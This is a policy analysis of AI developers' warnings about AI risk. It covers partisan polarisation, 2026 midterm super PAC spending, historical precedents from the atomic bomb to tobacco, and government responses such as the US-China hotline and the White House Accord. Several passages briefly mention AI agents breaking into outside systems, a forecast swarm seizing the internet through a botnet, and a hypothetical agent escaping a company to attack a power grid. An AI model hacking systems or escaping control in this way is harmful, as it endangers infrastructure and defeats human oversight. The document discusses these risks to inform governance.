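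American University's *Up and Down With… Polarisation?* (2025), which summarises research co-written by the sociologist Dana Fisher, describes two explanations for the split over climate among American political elites. One is that views on climate became part of people's political identity and both sides grew steadily more extreme. The other is that politicians use the issue strategically and play up the disagreement when a major event draws attention to it, so the divide widens and narrows over time. If the second explanation also holds for AI, a split is most likely to open during a burst of publicity like that of September 2026.

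People can divide over a proposed remedy as much as over the problem itself. *A Surprising Kind of Polarization We Don't Talk About*, from Outrage Overload, describes research by Kafka and Campbell on "solution spillover", in which people who repeatedly hear a problem paired with the other side's solution may start to doubt that the problem matters at all. For example, a Republican who dislikes new federal agencies may come to doubt the danger of AI if every warning about it ends with a call for a new agency. Developers could reduce this risk by supporting several remedies, including some that conservatives already like, such as liability through the courts.

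American voters have not yet split by party over regulating AI. The Rutgers survey of August 2026 found a gap of only five points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who wanted strict rules. But YouGov found that fear of extinction had risen sharply among liberals since 2023 and hardly at all among conservatives, and President Trump's description of the risks as a hoax gives his supporters a reason to dismiss them. There is some reassuring evidence from Europe, where *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal rules depended heavily on whether people thought existing EU regulation went far enough, and did not simply follow party cues.

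Politicians may divide over AI before voters do. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn what makes an apparently bipartisan issue partisan. In *AIPolitics 19*, the commentator Saunders expects AI to enter party politics through existing divisions, as trade and immigration did, but thinks that for now it divides each party internally.

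### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

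Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. The condition formally separates the company from the campaigning, but a voter who sees an attack advertisement is unlikely to know about that condition.

Both networks have one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so neither was trying to make AI a party issue. Their most expensive race was a Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million,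 or 42% of the two networks' spending on all the primaries.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores, and that money might have done more in a race where the candidates disagreed about AI.

In the general election, the largest network put most of its money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races also lost. These losses are weak evidence of the effect of AI money, because Republicans did badly in general and Democrats won control of Congress.

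Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. This could start to make AI a party issue. If Democrats conclude that attacking AI wins elections, Republicans may feel pressure to defend it, and warnings about loss of control could get mixed up with arguments about electricity bills. But the ballot results suggest that dislike of data centres extends well beyond one party, because results this consistent usually require votes from both.

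For a developer, campaign spending is a riskier way to raise awareness than publishing evidence, because it ties the warning to particular candidates and makes the safety cause look like one side of a commercial feud between Anthropic and people close to OpenAI. The best argument for spending is that opponents of regulation would otherwise spend unopposed. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, started first with about $100 million, and Public First formed to counter it.

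### Fear, fatalism and threats

Someone who expects a catastrophe whatever anyone does has no reason to try to prevent it. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and "self-fulfilling". The belief can be self-fulfilling in the payoff model, because a developer facing a racing rival has no reason to hold back if it thinks its restraint would not lower the risk.

Fear alone doesn't usually make people give up. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on frightening messages and found that the messages generally influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they also told people what to do. But much of that research concerned personal health, where people can act on a warning directly, for example by quitting smoking. Citizens have no equally direct way to make AI safer, so a warning about AI needs to come with something they can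 do, such as supporting a particular bill.

In rare cases fear may contribute to violence. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, set a gate alight, and less than an hour later threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. According to the federal complaint, as reported by the public radio station WYSU (2026), he had written about AI's purported risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July.

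If the allegations are true, he feared extinction and acted partly on that fear. They don't show who persuaded him that extinction was a danger, or whether he would have become violent over something else. Other threats that spring had different or unknown motives. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that someone was going to kill a senior executive. The article traces the rise in violent rhetoric and threats to mounting opposition to AI in general, and describes a public wary of the technology and the social changes it is bringing.

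The threats have led executives to reconsider how they talk about their products. If companies respond by saying less about the dangers, the public loses information because of a few people's crimes. Violence also makes it easier for opponents to portray peaceful campaigners as extremists. Developers and campaigners can condemn violence plainly and avoid suggesting that lawful action is hopeless.

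### Rules made in a hurry

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch, argued that people worried about AI should put less effort into broad public advocacy and more into the quality of regulation. He pointed out that President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI safety and Britain had held a summit, although AI had done little harm so far. He thought governments were paying attention more because of impressive new models than because of campaigners. He expected substantial regulation to come anyway, and worried more that it would be based on a poor understanding of the risk.

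His example of a law that went wrong was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which passed with strong support from both parties. It banned people from bypassing copy protection even when they weren't infringing copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography.

Barnett's advice depends on regulation arriving without much public pressure, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress was still considering rival bills in October 2026. Waiting also lets companies keep building under the existing rules and, as Fox argues, they can use the time to make themselves harder to regulate. Anyone who benefits from the delay can try to prolong it by asking for more evidence.

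Still, governments can respond clumsily when they rush. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. Taken literally, the order would shut out foreign researchers who could test the models for dangers. There is no evidence that a developer's warning caused the order, but a vague warning about national security would leave officials free to choose a measure like this.

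Lawmakers can limit the damage from a hasty law by giving it an expiry date or requiring a review after two years. But this also gives opponents a second chance to end a good law, perhaps when the public has stopped paying attention. Starting with transparency laws, as Anthropic did, also reduces the risk of a badly aimed rule.

### Does Amodei follow his own advice?

In his January essay, Amodei advised people to avoid "doomerism", which he uses to mean treating AI risk quasi-religiously as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He also advised acknowledging uncertainty and intervening "as surgically as possible". He thought much stronger action might eventually be necessary, but only with better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

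In September, he forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, possibly through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He followed his own advice on tone by starting from a real incident, describing a specific mechanism and saying that the danger can be reduced.

He handles uncertainty less well. He calls the forecast a "worry" and says "could", but gives no probability. He also predicts what a swarm would be able to do, not that one will do it, and few readers will remember that distinction if the internet is still working in September 2027. Critics will say he raised a false alarm, and he could reply that the capability existed or that pacing prevented the disaster. Nobody could settle the argument without a probability or an agreed test.

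He could still fix this before the period begins in March 2027. He could say how likely he thinks the capability is, and ask evaluators to test on an isolated network whether a swarm can take over well-defended machines. If the swarm fails by a wide margin, he should publicly lower his estimate.

His proposals only partly fit the advice on surgical intervention. Embedded evaluators are a narrow measure that Anthropic adopted itself, but limits on the pace of a whole industry are much broader. In January he said such action would need stronger evidence, and in September he pointed to the hacking incident and to AI's growing role in building its successors. People can dispute whether that evidence is strong enough, but he raised his demands after the evidence changed, which is consistent with his January advice.

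## What did earlier warnings by scientists and industries achieve?

It may take years to learn how well AI developers' warnings have worked, but the results of some older warnings are already known. Physicists warned about the atomic bomb, biologists about their own experiments with DNA, chemists about damage to the ozone layer, and campaigners about nuclear war. Tobacco and oil companies instead played down harms they knew about. These cases can be compared by who gave the warning, what they risked by giving it, whether anyone could measure the danger or check compliance, and whether a substitute existed.

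### The atomic scientists, 1944–46

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned in London that the Allies were well on the way to an atomic bomb. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the project before they used the bomb. He thought that hiding it from a wartime ally would destroy the trust needed to negotiate controls later. In a July 1944 memorandum, he told President Roosevelt that without an agreement, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He later published the passage in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950).

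Bohr had met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, calls the meeting a disaster, as Churchill was busy preparing for D-Day and seems not to have let Bohr explain himself fully. Roosevelt was much more encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill signed *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the codeword for the bomb project. They rejected telling the world about the bomb and ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to his science adviser that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". The suspicion arose mainly from Bohr's contact with a Soviet physicist who had invited him to Moscow, although Bohr had drafted his refusal with the British Secret Service.

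Bohr had reached the two leaders who could act on his warning, and he understood the physics as well as anyone. But because everything happened in secret, nobody else could argue his case, and he learned only later that the leaders had rejected it.

In June 1945 James Franck and six other scientists on the bomb project sent the US Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (1945). They predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to United Nations representatives, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. They also recognised what Bostrom would later call an attention hazard. If an international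 agreement was unlikely, they wrote, it might be better to reveal nothing and leave other countries unsure whether a bomb would work, though silence might also increase mistrust.

After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak publicly. Physicists lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic research, in what the American Physical Society calls an unprecedented public relations campaign. In 1946, Congress put a civilian commission in charge. The physicists' book of essays, *One World or None*, sold 100,000 copies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Albert Einstein lent his name to a $1 million fund-raising drive, and radio announcers told listeners to inform themselves and form discussion groups.

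The radio campaign did little for international control. Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, blames a shortage of money, disagreements among the scientists and their failure to tell ordinary people what they could do. A survey from the summer of 1946 supports part of this explanation. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb but only a quarter admitted to being worried. Only one in seven of the unworried said there was no real threat. One respondent said, "I let the government worry about it," while others were too busy or thought worrying was pointless.

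Among respondents who knew what the United Nations was, an overwhelming majority opposed giving it control of the bomb. Most of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries could build a bomb fairly soon, so they accepted the scientists' facts but did not reach the same conclusion.

Public opinion still had some influence. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that domestic pressure made President Truman commit to the principle of international control before his secretary of state had sought anything from Moscow in return. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making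 bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, and the great powers would keep their veto. Each plan put one side at risk. Baruch's would have required the Soviets to reveal their uranium resources while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before they could be confident that nobody was secretly building a bomb.

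Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan that December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on cables from Stalin's files, reports that in November 1946 Stalin let his foreign minister add inspections to the Soviet proposals after the Americans publicly attacked them for omitting international control. But in August 1945 he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not slow it down.

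Melillo sees the radio campaign as the scientists' best hope of making Truman negotiate further. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even much better policymaking would probably have failed, because the two governments distrusted each other, had conflicting interests and could not agree on inspections. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. Zaidi and Dafoe's explanation is more convincing, because American voters could pressure Truman but not Stalin, and either man could block a deal.

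The scientists also faced government scrutiny for speaking up. The FBI collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein, and the Justice Department considered prosecuting Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. One of these bacteria, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria or other self-copying DNA. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that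 scientists might have to abandon worthwhile work.

The eleven signatories asked for a pause in their own field. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had done some of the experiments that caused the alarm, and Paul Berg had already held back one of his own. Time's *Doomsday* compared their appeal to one in 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, though not unanimously, that the research could resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. They required airlocks and protective clothing for the riskiest work and, for some experiments,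 bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Compliance was relatively easy to achieve. Few laboratories had the skills, their members knew each other, and the NIH paid for most American work and could withdraw its money. Scientists could do other experiments during the pause and use weakened bacteria after it. Within a few years they had enough experience to conclude that the dangers were minimal. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can jointly restrict their work at short notice, but it doesn't show that doing so prevented a disaster.

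Critics object that the scientists at Asilomar chose a question they could answer themselves. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015 that the scientists treated genetic engineering mainly as a problem of laboratory safety, which left little room for the public to ask what the technology was for. The organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Defenders of the meeting can reply that a narrow agenda let the scientists reach a decision in four days, and that 16 journalists were there to report on it.

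Later events partly support the critics. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. The panel studied the evidence for months and let the work proceed with extra safeguards, so people outside the field could evidently handle the question. The decision to set aside weapons had more serious consequences. At the time, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering, and a promise between academic biologists did nothing to stop it.

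### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Neither chemist had a product at stake, and industry attacked their work for years. Americans bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned most CFC aerosols.

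DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the science but promised in 1975 advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were a health hazard. It also looked for substitutes, but largely gave up when the threat of further regulation faded around 1980. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

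In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. In March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

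DuPont's motives are still in dispute. The business scholars James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that the company saw global limits as a chance to sell more profitable substitutes. It also had reason to fear strict American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont could have acted for either reason without caring about the ozone layer. Whatever its motives, its change of position helped because governments no longer faced united opposition from industry.

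Governments could also tell whether countries were complying. Few companies made CFCs, and anyone with the right instruments can measure the gases, which stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In terms of the payoff model, monitoring and trade restrictions reduced what a country could gain by cheating, and money from richer countries later reduced what poorer ones lost by complying. Every UN member has now joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

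Public concern came more than a decade before the treaty and was enough to change the market for spray cans in one country. The global phase-out also needed measurements that were hard to dispute and a producer that expected to sell substitutes.

### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The atomic scientists' movement had lost much of its support by the early 1950s, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Mass protest returned at the start of the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were adding new missiles. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the two countries freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and that November freeze proposals passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983,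 but the Senate did not.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan had seen it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". William Adams and colleagues polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their views on nuclear policy. The first American missiles of a new type arrived in Western Europe the same week as the broadcast, and a year later Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported a nuclear freeze.

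In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. Others credit Reagan's arms build-up, which they think forced the Soviets to bargain, or Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 wanting to cut military spending. The sequence of events suggests that each view is partly right. Reagan first proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, during huge protests in Western Europe, and some of his officials supported the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse. The protests plausibly helped prompt the proposal, but it took six years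 and a change of Soviet leader before Moscow agreed. Gorbachev was willing to accept both the proposal and inspections that Stalin would never have allowed.

The two countries also gave up relatively little, since they kept thousands of other warheads that could still deter an attack. The freeze, which would have stopped the whole arms race, never became policy. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

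### Companies that kept quiet

In January 1954 American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research. In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive, and in a 1969 memo a company executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The heads of seven companies still told Congress in 1994 that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years.

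In 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, told senior executives that most scientists thought burning fossil fuels was the most likely way for humans to change the climate. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections by the company's scientists had proved accurate. Exxon's newspaper advertisements contradicted its scientists by stressing how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and points out that its scientists published their research in journals, though the advertisements reached a much larger audience. In 2019 a New York judge found that the state had not proved that the company deceived investors.

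Tobacco and oil companies had far more to lose from honesty than DuPont did, because cigarettes and oil were their main business. They stayed silent and manufactured doubt, which helped them keep selling for decades, but independent scientists eventually established the dangers of both products. Doctors could study smokers without the tobacco companies' help, and scientists could measure carbon dioxide in the air. Outsiders can't study an undisclosed AI model in the same way, so an AI developer that stayed silent could hide more, and for longer.

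Candour might not have produced good laws quickly. After the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, Americans gave up cigarettes slowly, and views on climate change split by party long after the science was public. Still, a company that stays quiet deprives others of years in which they could have acted, including smokers who might have quit sooner.

### What accompanied awareness when it worked

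| Case | What speaking up could cost | Could people measure the danger? | Could others check compliance? | Was there a substitute? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1944–46 | Influence, and trust in their loyalty | Yes, after Hiroshima | Only with inspections Stalin would not accept | None for the bomb's military power | Civilian control at home, an arms race abroad |
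| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Delays to their own research | Not at first | Mostly, in a small field with one main funder | Other experiments and weakened bacteria | A seven-month pause, then guidelines |
| Ozone, 1974–87 | Industry attacks on the chemists; about 2% of DuPont's revenue | Yes | Yes, from production records and air samples | Yes, within a few years | A global phase-out |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–87 | Accusations of helping Moscow | Yes, though not the chance of war | Yes, with satellites and inspectors | Other nuclear weapons | No freeze, but one class of missiles banned |
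| Tobacco and oil companies | Their main business | Yes | Mostly | None as profitable | Decades of delay |

Wide public awareness of a danger did not guarantee coordination, and coordination sometimes succeeded without it. Almost every American had heard of the atomic bomb in 1946, but efforts to put it under international control failed. The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments succeeded, although few people outside biology knew about the technology when it began. In the successful cases, the people who had to hold back could do so without giving up much, and others could see whether they had.

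Some of these conditions themselves resulted from pressure. DuPont looked for substitutes when it expected regulation and largely stopped when it didn't. Inspections that were impossible under Stalin became possible under Gorbachev, although the weapons were no easier to hide or find. A warning may therefore work indirectly, by giving companies a reason to develop a substitute or governments a reason to accept inspectors.

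Five chosen cases cannot establish a rule. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. The cases are also famous, so they leave out warnings that everyone ignored and forgot. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a single large shock might have changed the outcome of the atomic negotiations, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They advise learning more from how people reasoned and reacted at the time than from the final outcome.

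AI developers stand to lose more than DuPont did if governments take their warnings seriously. Frontier models are the main business of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes them more like Exxon than DuPont in this respect. Private investors fund most AI development and want a return, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly depended on public grants.

The danger from AI is also harder to measure. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a computer, but they can't measure how close the world is to losing control of AI the way scientists could measure ozone loss. Zaidi and Dafoe note that people could see what an atomic bomb did to a city without needing a theory, while AI accidents can seem subtle or far-fetched until they happen.

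Checking compliance may be more feasible, because the specialised chips used for training come from a small number of suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and put any group of more than 16 advanced chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities. Chips would be the scarce material that inspectors count, as uranium was in the Baruch Plan. But better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same number of chips, so the agreement would also restrict some research. Inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce those restrictions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet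 exist.

The search for a substitute looks least promising. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, but no safer product would give a company or a country everything it hopes to get from more powerful AI. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, point out that some safety research also makes AI more capable, and that some safety measures only work with advanced AI. Existing models, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep using, could be a partial substitute. They might satisfy many customers, but would appeal less to a government that wants a military advantage. A country that can certainly strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

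## What have governments done after AI developers' warnings?

By the end of 2026, governments had responded to warnings about AI with declarations, company pledges, a few laws and an agreement to open a US-Chinese hotline. These responses differ in how much they commit anyone to do. A minister who calls AI dangerous has not committed to any action. A company's voluntary pledge names something it will do, but the company can drop it without a penalty. Breaking a binding rule carries a penalty. Compliance is verified only when someone outside the company has checked it.

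### From the pause letter to the first state laws

In March 2023, signatories of an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No government imposed one, and no leading company announced a pause. In May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

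Governments then moved unusually quickly. In July, seven American companies promised the White House they would test their models before release. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test models, though the institutes depended on companies to give them access voluntarily.

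Much of this did not last. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris. Both countries also dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year.

Binding rules came from the states. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harms. OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. In September 2025 Newsom signed the narrower SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety rules and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's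 RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than either. Its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before any of these warnings, but legislators were still negotiating the rules for the most powerful models when the 2023 warnings appeared.

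### September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, and in August Meta reported its own incident. In early September a researcher's resignation from Anthropic made AI risk front-page news. On 12 September Amodei published his call for pacing.

Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, and governments would require this of companies that did not volunteer. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

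Other companies responded within hours. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said OpenAI would give outside evaluators access too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

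President Trump was not persuaded, and on 14 September he asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said the day before that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

France convened the Security Council session on 23 September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that countries must regulate AI internationally as they once regulated the atom. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", Borenstein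 and Peltz reported. Xi Jinping, who was travelling to Washington that day, said during his visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

These were all statements of position. Britain's promise is the most specific, but the G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, could block an agreement.

### A hotline between governments that disagree about the danger

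At the end of Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Both governments scheduled the next round of talks for November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

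The published wording doesn't define an incident or require either government to report one. A channel like this can still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. A call from Washington could help if they believed it.

Trump agreed to the channel less than two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A leader who doesn't fear losing control of AI can still want a warning about a cyberattack, or a way to explain one. Governments can therefore coordinate on incidents without agreeing about extinction risk. They would find it much harder to agree on limits to the pace of development, because a government that sees no danger has little reason to accept them.

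### The White House Accord

Four days after the hotline announcement, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but that neither company signed.

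The Accord describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, both during training and after release, and make sure they don't hack into systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

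None of the four layers limits how fast a company can advance. The external auditor resembles the embedded evaluator in Amodei's first step, but an auditor may visit only once a year, while an embedded evaluator has access to the company's daily work. The auditor also reports to the company's own board. A board committee can be an effective check if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee's account of what the auditor found.

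Nothing in the Accord is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". An executive order he signed the same day requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The Accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

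Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have not agreed on a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and so now leads the government's talks with companies about a safety pledge. He may be better at protecting the companies' confidential information than at telling the public whether they did what they promised.

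### Federal investigators ask questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power to compel answers than the task force. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency had opened the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

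A subpoena is binding, but it only requires a company to hand over information. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as telling customers that a product is safe when the company knows it isn't. The agency has no general power to decide how quickly a company may improve its models.

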